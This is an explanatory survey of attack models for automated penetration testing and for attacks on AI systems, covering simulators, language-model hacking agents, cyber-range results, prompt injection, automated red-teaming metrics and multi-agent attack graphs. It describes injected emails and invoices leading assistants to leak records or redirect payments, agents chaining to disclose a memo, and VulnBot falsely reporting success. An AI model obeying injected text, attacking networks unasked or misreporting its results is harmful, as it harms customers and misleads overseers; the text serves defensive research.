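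CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, begins after the attacker has captured one machine. Acting only from machines it already owns, the agent can attack the one it is on, attack another remotely, or connect to another. In one sample network, the attacker starts on a Windows 7 computer, finds stored login details and uses them to move towards a database. This route is much closer to path a-c-d. A simulated defender can detect infected machines and reinstall their software, which takes them away from the attacker, so CyberBattleSim drops the monotonicity assumption that keeps attack graphs small.

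CyberBattleSim is much simpler than a real network. It represents each exploit as an entry with a fixed chance of success and runs no attack code. The simulated networks are also small, usually with 10 to 20 machines.

### Attacker and defender as a game

The defender in CyberBattleSim reacts to the attacker but doesn't anticipate its choices. Game theory studies situations in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

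Suppose the attacker has just taken over W and has time for only one route to D. The direct route, step b, works with probability 0.3, and the route through F, step c followed by step d, works with probability 0.4. The defender can watch only one route and will stop any attack on it. If the defender always watches the route through F, the attacker takes the direct route and succeeds with probability 0.3. If the defender always watches the direct route, the attacker goes through F and succeeds with probability 0.4.

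The defender does better by choosing at random which route to watch. If the defender watches the direct route with probability q, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − q) through b and 0.4q through F. These are equal when q is 3/7, and either route then works with probability about 0.17. By the same reasoning, the attacker should choose b with probability 4/7. The attacker uses the weaker route more often because the defender guards the stronger one more often. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

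Hammar and a colleague built a small two-sided model that plays out over many turns. It has four nodes, one for the attacker's computer and three for the defender's side, including the data the attacker wants. Each defended node has a defence value for each type of attack, a matching attack value, and a value for detection. On each turn, the attacker either looks up a node's defences or adds one to an attack value. The defender adds one to a defence value or to detection. When any attack value exceeds its matching defence value, the attacker captures the node and can see its neighbours. After an attack that doesn't capture the node, the defender notices with probability

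p = detection value / (w + 1)

where w is the highest value allowed.

If a node has a defence value of 2, a detection value of 3 and w is 9, an attacker starting from 0 needs three attacks of that type. The first two each carry a 0.3 risk of discovery, so the chance of capturing the node unnoticed is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the defender leaves the node unchanged. A defender who kept raising the same defence value would block that type of attack forever, but the attacker could switch to another type, and the defender can't see the attack values. The model captures this guessing well, but it contains no services, passwords or software, so a policy learned in it is little guide to testing any particular network.

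### Four kinds of realism

These models are realistic in different respects, which a single ranking would hide. Wang and colleagues classify research on automated penetration testing along four dimensions:

- **Objective.** A study may automate individual technical tasks, the choice of what to do next ("policy automation"), or the whole process.
- **Network attributes.** They can be hypothetical numbers or "authentic" details such as operating systems and known flaws.
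- **Dependence between actions.** Actions can be isolated, or one action's result can be a precondition of another.
- **Change.** A static network never changes. A semi-dynamic one changes only in response to the attacker or defender, while a fully dynamic one also changes by itself, as when staff turn off their computers in the evening.

All the models in this table automate only the choice of action.

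| Model | Network attributes | Actions | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-node game | Hypothetical | Isolated | Semi-dynamic |
| Network Attack Simulator | Authentic | Isolated | Static |
| CyberBattleSim | Authentic | Dependent | Semi-dynamic |
| AutoPT-Sim | Either | Either | Any of the three |

CyberBattleSim is labelled "authentic" because its machines have real kinds of software, but the label is generous because the attacks on them are simulated. The dimensions also leave out whether the success probabilities are accurate, which matters a great deal for an agent that learns from them.

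Of the 65 studies Wang and colleagues classified, 55 used authentic attributes and 36 had dependent actions. But 43 used static networks and only two used fully dynamic ones, which had between 10 and 21 machines. Only five studies automated the whole process, from choosing an attack to carrying it out.

Wang and colleagues designed AutoPT-Sim to cover the missing combinations. It represents a network as a graph G = (V, E, X), where V is the set of devices, E the connections between them, and X their attributes. A generator produces networks in three layouts. The most detailed has an outer zone facing the internet, a general business zone, and a sensitive zone with the strictest controls. Machines in the same local network tend to run similar software and share flaws, as they would in one department of a company. The agent also has incomplete information, and a scan reveals a service's version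 only half the time. The attacker's actions follow the tactics in ATT&CK, and researchers can choose how the defender behaves.

An agent could learn bad habits from some of AutoPT-Sim's simplifications. By default, every connection works in both directions, so if W can reach D, D can also reach W. Real firewalls often forbid this, so a user has to add one-way links to the generator. The simulator also derives an exploit's chance of success from its CVSS and Exploit Prediction Scoring System scores, although neither measures that chance. An agent trained on these numbers would learn to prefer flaws that are severe or popular with attackers, even when others are easier to exploit on the target machine.

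### From the simulator to a real network

A policy is useful for testing a company only if it works outside the simulator. The direct test would be to train an agent, stop its learning, and run it on both a simulated network and a matching network of real or virtual machines.

There is little evidence on how well policies trained in simulators transfer to real networks, and it is mostly second-hand. Tung and colleagues, citing earlier work, state that they transfer poorly. Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *APT-Agent*, reviewed four reinforcement-learning systems and concluded that such methods depend heavily on the simulator's accuracy and struggle in realistic settings. Neither team tested transfer directly.

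An agent trained in a simulator will probably struggle on a network that differs from it. A Q-learning table built for W, F and D has no entries for a fourth machine, so the agent would have to learn again when the company added one. Simulators also leave out problems that an agent needs to practise handling. When Tung and colleagues tried OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, on virtual machines, its connection to a captured machine failed eight times in three runs. In a static simulator, an agent never loses a captured machine, so it has no reason to learn to secure its access before moving on.

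Lore's results are more encouraging. It compromised nearly all the machines in Holm and Helgeson's tests, and according to Tung and colleagues, it uses reinforcement learning to carry out attack paths. The tests ran on a cyber range with working machines, so attackers that learn can succeed outside a simulator. But the tests didn't compare how Lore performs on the range and in simulation, and somebody has to add each new exploit by hand.

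### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal and the results so far and proposes a command. Other software runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next one. Nobody has to write out preconditions and effects, because the model can draw on what it learned about thousands of programs and attacks during training.

The attack model is therefore largely implicit. After an agent takes a-b, a reader can't tell from its log whether it considered c or would have tried c if b had failed. The agent's knowledge can also be wrong. When Li and colleagues tested an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, 16 of the 53 attack modules it called in one set of runs didn't exist.

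Long tests are also difficult because the model can attend to only a limited amount of text and may overlook a fact in the middle of a long record. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures of VulnBot, a team of cooperating agents that share notes in plain text. VulnBot sometimes confused its own machine with the target and searched the wrong one. In other cases, the secret it was looking for appeared in the middle of a long output, but the summary left it out. VulnBot also repeated stages it had already completed and sometimes reported success when it had only worked out how an attack might go. Most of these failed attempts ended before the 40-round limit, so more rounds alone wouldn't have helped.

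A related problem is failure to backtrack. An agent that has spent an hour on b may keep trying variations of it when it should return to W and try c. To backtrack, the agent needs a record that c was possible and that b failed.

Researchers try to prevent these errors by keeping part of the attack model outside the language model. PentestGPT, an early system from 2023, kept a tree of tasks and sub-tasks in ordinary language. Later systems use a database of facts, a graph of possible steps or a list of what has failed. In the example, such a record might show that the attacker controls W, b has failed and c is untried.

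### The same agent with and without a record

Li and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether this helps. Their system, APT-Agent, supports the language model with two modules. A correction module compares each attack module name the model generates with a list of 3,253 real ones and substitutes the closest match. A memory module records each command and whether it succeeded, and gives the model this record before its next decision.

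APT-Agent, running on GPT-4o, was tested against seven services on Metasploitable 2, a virtual machine that its makers left vulnerable for training. The agent had to retrieve a file and had ten attempts at each service. Later runs removed one or both aids.

| Version | Successes out of 70 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both aids | 59 | 84.3% |
| No correction module | 50 | 71.4% |
| No memory module | 46 | 65.7% |
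| Neither | 38 | 54.3% |

The memory module added 13 successes with the correction module and 12 without it, so its benefit didn't depend on the correction module. If the attempts were independent, a gap as large as 59 successes against 46 would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Attempts on the same service are probably not fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

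The form of the record also mattered. In a smaller comparison with five runs per method, the agent succeeded in all five runs with the short list of commands and results, and 16.7% of its commands were repeats. With the whole conversation, it succeeded twice, and 40.5% of its commands were repeats. With periodic summaries, it succeeded only once, and 68.8% were repeats, because the summaries often dropped details it needed later. Five runs are too few to rank the methods precisely, but VulnBot's summaries lost information in the same way.

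One of their efficiency figures is doubtful. They limited each stage to 30 rounds, but report that without the memory module the agent needed an average of 52 rounds for the last stage of one attack.

Li and colleagues conclude that reliability depends less on the size of the language model than on safeguards like these. Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because two weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama3-7B, never carried out a successful exploit. The test was also fairly easy, because the agent attacked a single machine and never had to move to another, and when an attack required guessing a password, it received a short list that included the right one.

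### A graph of verified facts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues put more of the attack model outside the language model. Their agent, Intentest, stores each verified finding as a fact in a graph and each proposed line of attack as an "intent". An intent must start from facts already in the graph, and it leads to new facts if it succeeds. In the example, "attacker controls W" would lead to separate intents for b and c. If b failed, c would still be in the graph for another agent to try.

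Intentest solved 30 of 34 web-security puzzles from hacking competitions (88.2%), while VulnBot, the best of the five other systems tested, solved 15 (44.1%). All six systems used the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The difference was larger on the hard puzzles, where Intentest solved 75% and VulnBot 25%. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, solved 41.2% overall and none of the hard puzzles.

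Every system used the same language model, so a stronger model can't explain the gap. But the systems differed in their tools, prompts and ways of dividing the work, and any of these could explain part of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues never ran Intentest without the graph, because removing it would have meant rebuilding the whole system.

One component of the Intentest agent searches a library of past attacks and recommends what to try next. When this component was removed, Intentest solved exactly the same puzzles but needed an average of 11 rounds for each success instead of 7.

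Intentest treats facts as permanent once it has verified them, which brings back the monotonicity assumption. This is harmless in a puzzle with no defender, but on a company network the agent could keep planning from a fact that is no longer true.

dos Santos (2026), in *Thinking in Graphs*, makes a bolder argument. Many people believe that AI agents can't combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack. He argues that the fault lies in keeping findings as a flat list in the model's context, and that an agent with a graph database could retrieve a complete attack path with a single query.

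His demonstration supports only part of this. He wrote a 48-node graph by hand for an invented company network, and the database found an eight-node path from a medium-severity weakness to full control. The answer took up about 54 tokens, the units of text a language model reads, compared with about 3,500 for the data behind the graph. This 98% reduction doesn't count the work of building the graph. No agent took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model would record its findings correctly, and a wrong entry would produce a wrong path. Dos Santos acknowledges both limits and calls building the graph reliably the main open problem.

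### Advice from a game

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) connects a language-model agent to a game called Cut-the-Rope. An attacker already somewhere in the network moves along a path towards a target, while a defender who doesn't know where the attacker is inspects one place at a time. The equilibrium gives the defender's best way to spread inspections and the attacker's best path.

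About every 80 tool calls, a language model turns the agent's logs into an attack graph. A program calculates the equilibrium in under five milliseconds, and the agent receives a short digest of the result, which can be generated by either fixed rules or a language model. The agent ran on alias1, a language model made by the researchers' own company, Alias Robotics, and had 40 minutes to solve one exercise.

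| Guidance | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Digest written by fixed rules | 3 of 15 | 20.0% |
| Digest written by a language model | 6 of 14 | 42.9% |

The summary of their results highlights a rise from 20.0% to 42.9%, but this compares two kinds of digest, and the rate without guidance was 13.3%. Even the gap between 13.3% and 42.9% amounts to four extra successes, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

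The experiment also doesn't show that game theory caused the improvement. Both digests used the same kind of equilibrium calculation, but the agent had only one more success with the digest written by fixed rules than with no guidance. The language model may have helped simply by reviewing the agent's progress and giving it advice. A fourth group, with advice from a language model but no game-theoretic analysis, would have tested this.

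Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also held contests in which each team attacked its opponent while defending its own system. Guiding only the attacking agent didn't help. Teams that did this won 33.3% of matches and lost 42.9% against unguided teams in one contest, and won 19% and lost 23.8% in the other, with the rest drawn. Guiding only the defending agent worked better, with 57.1% wins and 28.6% losses in the first contest and 25% wins and 15% losses in the second. The researchers suspect that guided attackers kept trying paths that the opponent had already closed. If so, an explicit attack model can worsen an agent's results when it goes out of date faster than the agent updates it.

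Teams whose attacker and defender shared one graph won more often than they lost against unguided teams in both contests, by 52.4% to 28.6% in one but only 38.1% to 33.3% in the other.

### Searching over tested exploits

Tung and colleagues at the Singapore Armed Forces wanted to generate attack paths for a large defence exercise. They first tried two existing agents on the exercise's network of 46 machines. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than GPT-4o, and each ran three times, for 2 to 5.5 hours each time.

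Unlike the agents in earlier studies, both agents kept track of what they had learned, and Tung and colleagues suggest that lost context may no longer be a problem for current models. Yet neither agent moved from one machine to another. One never gained access. It ruled out attacks that a human tester would have tried because version numbers didn't match, and it kept returning to weaknesses of little value. The other gained access every time but didn't stabilise it. A better record of past actions might not have prevented these errors of judgement.

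Their own system, AEGIS, starts with full access to the network, as the organisers of an exercise have. It tests each exploit separately and builds an attack graph from those that work. It then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching choices and returns to earlier branches when one gives poor results. The search favours exploits with a high estimated chance of working, but also gives some weight to those it has tried less often. If c failed from W, AEGIS would set c's value at W to zero and turn to b. It could still try c later from another position.

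AEGIS ran on Kimi K2 0905, a model with downloadable weights, and produced paths that crossed several machines to reach the one that controls the network's accounts. Tung and colleagues used three of these paths in the exercise. Afterwards, 75 participants rated scenarios written by AEGIS and by human experts, without knowing which were which. Average ratings for learning, engagement, believability and challenge were nearly identical.

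The ratings measure the paths' value for training. The AEGIS paths were also simpler, capturing three or four machines each, while the human ones captured 11 and 28. The study does not isolate the effect of the attack graph. AEGIS succeeded where the two other agents had failed, but it also had full access to every machine and used a different language model. Tung and colleagues consider this access a substantial advantage and expect the advantage to shrink as models improve.

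### Cyber-range results in late 2026

Newer models have done much better than the two agents that failed on the Singapore network. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges to measure what language models can do without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which simulates a small company with weak defences. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

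The hardest is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If the runs were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

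Zero Energy's network had no planted route to compromise, as Zorz (2026) also stresses in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The models found attack paths that the builders hadn't put there, whereas an agent on a range with a planted route has to find an attack that the builders have already thought of. An attack tree drawn up from the builders' plans would therefore have missed the paths the models found.

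In introducing the results, the AI Security Institute describes no task tree, attack graph or separate state record, so the success can't count as evidence for or against giving agents one. GPT-4o gained almost 19 percentage points from APT-Agent's memory module, but a model that already succeeds in every run can't improve its success rate on the same range. Testing the benefit for such models would require a harder network, or measuring time, cost and the number of different paths found.

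Some conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking, so members of the public wouldn't get the same performance. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was monitoring the network. An agent on an unmonitored network can make mistakes that would otherwise alert defenders.

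## Attack models when the target is an AI system

The language models described so far attacked ordinary networks. Companies also run language models inside their networks, and an outsider may be able to use these against the company. Suppose the company in the example adds an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up records in D and sends replies. An outsider emails the assistant, and it replies with another customer's record. The attacker has read part of D without controlling W or F, and repairing the weaknesses behind steps a, b, c and d would not have prevented it.

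A vulnerability scan would probably miss this path, since every program on it may be up to date. The weakness is in how the assistant tends to respond to certain text.

### Weaknesses without a patch

Many such weaknesses arise because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST, 2025). The company's instructions and the customer's email reach the model as one body of text, so a sentence in the email can work as an instruction. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. They are direct if the attacker uses the model themselves, and indirect if the attacker places text in an email, document or web page that the model reads while working for somebody else.

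The outcome can also change from one attempt to the next. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an email that fails today may succeed tomorrow even if neither the email nor the system has changed.

A developer can train the model to resist such text, or filter it out, but it is hard to know how much either helps. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no proofs of security, and that developers adopt many defences because they seem to work in practice. Removing a precondition is more dependable. If the assistant's account can open only the sender's own record, no wording in an email will make it disclose someone else's, unless the permission system has a flaw. Vassilev and colleagues similarly suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the harm its output can do.

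The servers and programs around the model still have ordinary flaws, so the company needs its original attack model as well.

### What the model has to specify

An attack model for an AI system has six parts. For the email assistant, they could be:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | the violation the attacker wants | the assistant discloses another customer's record |
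| Access | what the attacker can control | sending emails, with no login |
| Knowledge | what the attacker knows about the system | only what its replies reveal |
| Attack surface | where the attacker's input enters | the text of incoming emails |
| Query budget | how many attempts the attacker gets | 100 emails |
| Test for success | the evidence that counts | a protected record in an outgoing email |

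A result is hard to interpret unless the report states what access and knowledge the attacker had and how many attempts they made. A report that "the assistant resisted attack" could describe one email from an outsider or a month of attempts by an employee who knew the assistant's instructions.

### The NIST taxonomy and ATLAS

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is NIST's standard vocabulary for the first three parts. It separates predictive AI, such as a program that labels emails as spam, from generative AI, such as the assistant. It then classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Generative systems have four kinds of attacker goal:

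| Goal | What it could mean for the assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Availability breakdown | it becomes too slow or unreliable to use |
| Integrity violation | it gives customers false information that suits the attacker |
| Privacy compromise | it discloses customer records or its own confidential instructions |
| Misuse enablement | it produces material that its owner has tried to prevent |

The taxonomy also lists four capabilities for attacks on generative systems. Query access lets the attacker send inputs to the model, and resource control lets them change documents or web pages that the model will read. Training data control lets them influence what the model learns, and model control lets them alter the model itself. The outsider in the example has resource control, because the assistant reads the email as part of its work, and some query access, because the assistant replies.

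An attacker may tamper with a model before the company downloads it, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which hidden behaviour survived further training by the new user. An attack model that starts from the finished network would leave out such tampering.

An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box, where they know everything about it, to black-box, where they know little or nothing and use it as any customer could. Grey-box attacks lie in between. A black-box test resembles most real attacks more closely, while a white-box test shows how well the system resists attack in the worst case.

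The taxonomy classifies attacks but usually doesn't show which attacks lead to others. One exception is model extraction, in which the attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because it gives a black-box attacker much of the knowledge a white-box attacker has. In attack-graph terms, that knowledge is a postcondition of the extraction and a precondition of the next attack.

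MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems in the style of ATT&CK. One of its cases, described in CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, is a 2020 attack by Microsoft's red team on an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to get the original to approve requests it should have refused.

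The May 2026 release of ATLAS had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, since an intruder moving towards an AI system behaves much like any other intruder. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways to use or obtain the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practise on. The borrowed tactics are sometimes out of date. For example, the May release still included Defense Evasion, which ATT&CK had split in two the month before.

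ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE counted 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that much of the new material concerns language models and agents. It also describes early work on emulating attacks against company chatbots, with plans to connect this work to Caldera.

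The number of entries is a poor guide to how often criminals attack AI. The Microsoft case was an exercise by the company's own staff, although CyberDefenders calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems". ATLAS partly addresses this by rating each technique's maturity. A technique rated "Feasible", for example, has worked in research, which is weaker evidence of danger than use in a crime.

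### Red-teaming as a search

An attack graph for a network has a limited number of steps to examine, but the inputs to a language model are practically unlimited. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2025), a survey of 129 papers, therefore describes automated red-teaming as a search with three components. The state space is the set of inputs the search could try, the search goal is the kind of output it is meant to find, and the search operation is how it turns one candidate input into the next.

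In one common arrangement, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, language models do most of the work:

1. An attacker model proposes an input.
2. The target system responds.
3. A judge, which may be another language model, scores the response against the objective.
4. The attacker model uses the score to propose a better input.
5. The search stops when the judge reports a success or the query budget runs out.

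Automated search needs only query access, and no one has to revise the inputs. Lin and colleagues warn that such searches often lack diversity. A search with 50 successes may have found 50 versions of one weakness, so the number of successes doesn't show how many repairs the system needs. They recommend combining automated search with strategies that people have discovered, to cover areas it would otherwise miss.

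The usual measure is the attack success rate, which Lin and colleagues define as

ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

where D is the set of test inputs, |D| is their number, and I(Qᵢ) is 1 if the system complies with input Qᵢ and 0 if it does not. The difficulty is deciding what counts as complying. Some studies look for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology, and others ask a language model to judge. A test based on phrases could count a meaningless reply as a success simply because it contains no apology.

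Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the measured success rate when real successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes but also wrongly flags 5% of failures. It will report 18 real successes and 49 false ones, so the measured success rate will be 6.7% instead of 2%, and almost three-quarters of the reported successes will be false. A search guided by this judge may get worse as it continues, because failed inputs that the judge misclassifies score as well as inputs that defeat the target.

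*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends counting both false alarms and missed successes. It also warns that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible, so testers should repeat the run and report the results together. The inputs also have to suit the application, because a banking chatbot that does well on general questions may do badly on questions about accounts. Success rates from different sets of inputs aren't comparable.

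A low attack success rate isn't always good, since an assistant that refused every request would score zero. Lin and colleagues use the term "overkill" for refusals of harmless questions that contain an alarming word. A company choosing between two assistants therefore needs to know both how often each resists attacks and how often each refuses ordinary customers.

### Why the query budget matters

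If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works 2% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.98 |

One tester could report that an assistant resists 98% of attacks, and another that attacks on the same assistant succeed 87% of the time, only because the second tester counted a series of 100 attempts as one attack. Neither figure means much unless the tester also reports the budget, meaning the number of attempts allowed per attack.

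A run without any successes can mislead in the same way. If testers make 100 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 0.95.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, an assumption that also caused problems for planning models. Because a language model's replies vary randomly, repeating an attempt is more worthwhile than retrying a failed exploit, but it may help less than the formula predicts. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every input has a one in 50 chance of working on each attempt, or that two inputs in 100 always work and the other 98 never do. If the attacker picks one input at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 0.87 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Testers can distinguish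 the two cases by repeating individual inputs and reporting the results for each.

The budget also depends on an assumption about what the defenders will notice. The company might block a sender after a hundred strange emails from one address, but it would not notice a hundred attempts on a private copy of the model.

### Attack graphs for several agents

In many applications, one agent's output becomes another's input. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats to agents by whether they come from flaws in the agent itself, from outside attackers, or from the agent's interactions with tools, people or other agents. It describes research on the risks of interaction between agents as "largely exploratory".

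*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack-graph generator MulVAL to applications built from language-model agents. Its input facts describe agents instead of hosts, including which agents receive user input, which language model each agent runs on, what tools it has, where it sends its output and which safeguards it lacks. Rules then derive what an attacker could achieve. Under one rule, in simplified form, an agent can be led to act beyond its job if the agent before it is open to prompt injection, its own language model has a suitable weakness, and it can reach the internet.

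MulVAL normally takes its list of weaknesses from CVE records, but Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent database for language models. They started one with 44 records, which cover 37 model versions and come from three papers and their own experiments. Each record applies to a particular version, so a company has to check it again whenever the supplier updates the model.

ATAG was tested on two applications, both of which ran every agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One was a trip planner with three agents that ran in sequence. The first agent interpreted the user's request, the second researched the destination and the third wrote the itinerary. The graph showed a path on which the attacker's instruction entered through the first agent, led the second to an unreliable source and put false information into the itinerary. The whole path depended on the first agent not checking its input.

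The second application answered emails. One agent coordinated four others that fetched, sorted, prioritised and answered the messages. The graph's path ran through several agents and ended with the disclosure of private data from the inbox. It also included an earlier goal, the disclosure of an agent's instructions, which helped the attacker prepare the final step.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every attack they had demonstrated. Because they wrote the rules for these attack scenarios themselves, the tests show that MulVAL's notation can express attacks on groups of agents, but not that ATAG would find an attack nobody had described in its rules. A stronger test would be to finalize the rules and then let an independent team attack, as Sommestad and Sandström did for ordinary networks. Gandhi and colleagues left larger applications to future work.

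The graph treats a weakness as either present or absent, so one that can be exploited 2% of the time looks the same as one that can be exploited 64% of the time. ATAG accounts for this difference when it ranks paths, by multiplying published attack success rates along each path. But those rates come from experiments that may have used different budgets and tests for success. Multiplying them also assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful when every agent runs on the same language model. ATAG scores each agent by multiplying the success rate by the agent's number of connections, a rough measure of impact. An agent with a single connection would score low even if that connection let it make payments.

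### Testing the red-teaming services

If an automated service finds no weakness, either the agent resisted or the service was bad at attacking. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, built a benchmark to measure the services themselves. It has 46 scenarios in ten open-source applications, including a coding agent, an email assistant, a trading agent and a banking assistant. They define a scenario as

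σ = ⟨A, s₀, P, g, C, O⟩

A is the application, s₀ its initial state, P the security policy it should uphold, and g the violation the attacker seeks. C specifies the attacker's limits, including which interfaces they can use and how many messages they can send. O is the oracle, a program that checks records and other evidence in the application to determine whether the attack succeeded, regardless of what the red-teaming service reports.

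Zhou and colleagues ran each of four services three times on every scenario, for 552 runs in total. A service could send up to ten messages when it attacked the agent directly, but could plant only one piece of text when it attacked indirectly.

| Service | Verified successes in 138 runs | Success rate | Scenarios with at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyRIT | 35 | 25.4% | 15 of 46 |
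| Dreadnode | 35 | 25.4% | 15 of 46 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25.4% | 14 of 46 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21.0% | 12 of 46 |

The gap between DeepTeam and the others is small enough to be due to chance. Combining services helped only a little, since the four together covered 18 scenarios. Four of those 18 depended on a single successful run. No service succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios for the banking assistant, the smart home and the agent that manages computer clusters.

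These results also show why an average success rate poorly predicts the outcome of repeated attempts. If each of PyRIT's runs had an independent 25.4% chance of success, PyRIT should have succeeded at least once in about 58% of the scenarios. It did so in 33%, because its successes were concentrated in scenarios where it succeeded repeatedly.

In one scenario, the oracle gave a quarter of the credit for each secret the agent disclosed and counted any credit above zero as a success, so a success could be partial. PyRIT earned full credit in 29 of its 35 successful runs, and Promptfoo in 25.

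One banking scenario shows why the oracle checks records instead of replies. The attacker submits an invoice with a note intended to redirect the payment, and a user then asks the assistant to help pay the bill. In one run, the assistant chose the attacker as the payee, selected a payment method and asked the user to confirm. A judge that read only this reply might well have reported a successful theft. But the oracle recorded the attack as a failure because the run ended there and no money left the account.

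The opposite error can also occur, because an agent may refuse in its reply after a tool has already carried out the action. Similarly, an agent's statement that it has disclosed a secret doesn't prove a leak, because the agent might have made the secret up.

The banking assistant still acted dangerously by proposing the wrong payee. The benchmark sent no further messages from the user, so the experiment doesn't show whether a busy customer would have noticed the name before confirming. Zhou and colleagues stress that a negative result means only that the service did not demonstrate the attack under the test conditions, not that the agent is secure.

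Another case supports this warning. In an application for office teams, an ordinary member could contact one agent but not a second agent that held a confidential memo. Promptfoo, acting as that member, was refused at first. A few messages later, the first agent requested the memo's contents from the second and posted them to the group. The connection between the two agents gave the attacker access, much as D's trust in the backup account does in step d. In the main experiment, Promptfoo had failed in all three of its runs on this scenario, but three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 63%.

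The success rates may not apply to newer systems. Eight of the ten applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini and the other two on Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models well behind the best available when the study appeared. Zhou and colleagues also replaced some outside services, such as a stock-trading system, with simulations, which they acknowledge can affect how an application behaves.

The limits on attempts matter at least as much. At GPT-4.1 mini's prices, the text that PyRIT processed in an average run would cost between half a cent and two cents, and the run took about two minutes. An attacker could make 100 such runs in under three and a half hours for less than $2, whereas the experiment included three runs per service.

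## How the classes relate and why no universal method exists

Attack trees, attack graphs and POMDPs can all describe the same attack on database D, and each leaves out something that another includes. Researchers have tried to organise the classes, but they started from different questions, so one classification can group methods that another separates.

### Three classifications

Lallie and colleagues sort models by how they present an attack. Their use-case family includes misuse cases, misuse sequence diagrams and CORAS, and their temporal family includes the kill chain and the Diamond Model. Attack trees, attack graphs, fault trees, event trees, decision trees and Petri nets are graph-based. This classification is broad enough to include stage models and is useful for choosing what to draw, but it is less helpful for calculation. It puts attack trees and state graphs in the same family,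 although a person can write a small tree by hand and a state graph usually needs a program.

Kordy and colleagues cover a narrower range, the methods based on directed acyclic graphs, in which no sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point. This excludes any state graph with a loop. They found more than 30 such methods as of 2012 and classify them first by whether they model attacks, defences or both, and then by whether they represent time and order. An attack tree with plain AND nodes models attacks without order, and adding SAND nodes gives it order. Their 11 further criteria include whether software exists and whether anyone except the inventors has used the method.

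Hoffmann uses a grid to classify the decision a simulated attacker faces. Its rows show what the attacker is uncertain about, and its columns show what an action can do.

| Attacker's uncertainty | Actions only capture the next machine | Actions bring any kind of gain, never a loss | Actions can change anything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Core Security's planning model | Dependency graphs, MulVAL | State graphs |
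| Whether an action works | The same model as an MDP | Bayesian attack graphs | General MDPs |
| The state of the network | The same model as a POMDP | POMDPs in which gains are permanent | Sarraute and colleagues' POMDP, where exploits can crash machines |

The definitions of state graphs and Bayesian attack graphs show where they belong on the grid, although Hoffmann did not place them on it. All four steps of the example network fit the left-hand column, because each needs control of one machine and gives access to another. A step that needed both control of W and a password from F would belong in the middle column.

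Some of the cells contained problems with no established name, so Hoffmann named them. One is the "Canadian Hacker Problem", after the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a traveller may find roads blocked. The hacker has to try an exploit to learn whether a route is blocked but, unlike the traveller, never has to go back, because the hacker keeps every captured machine.

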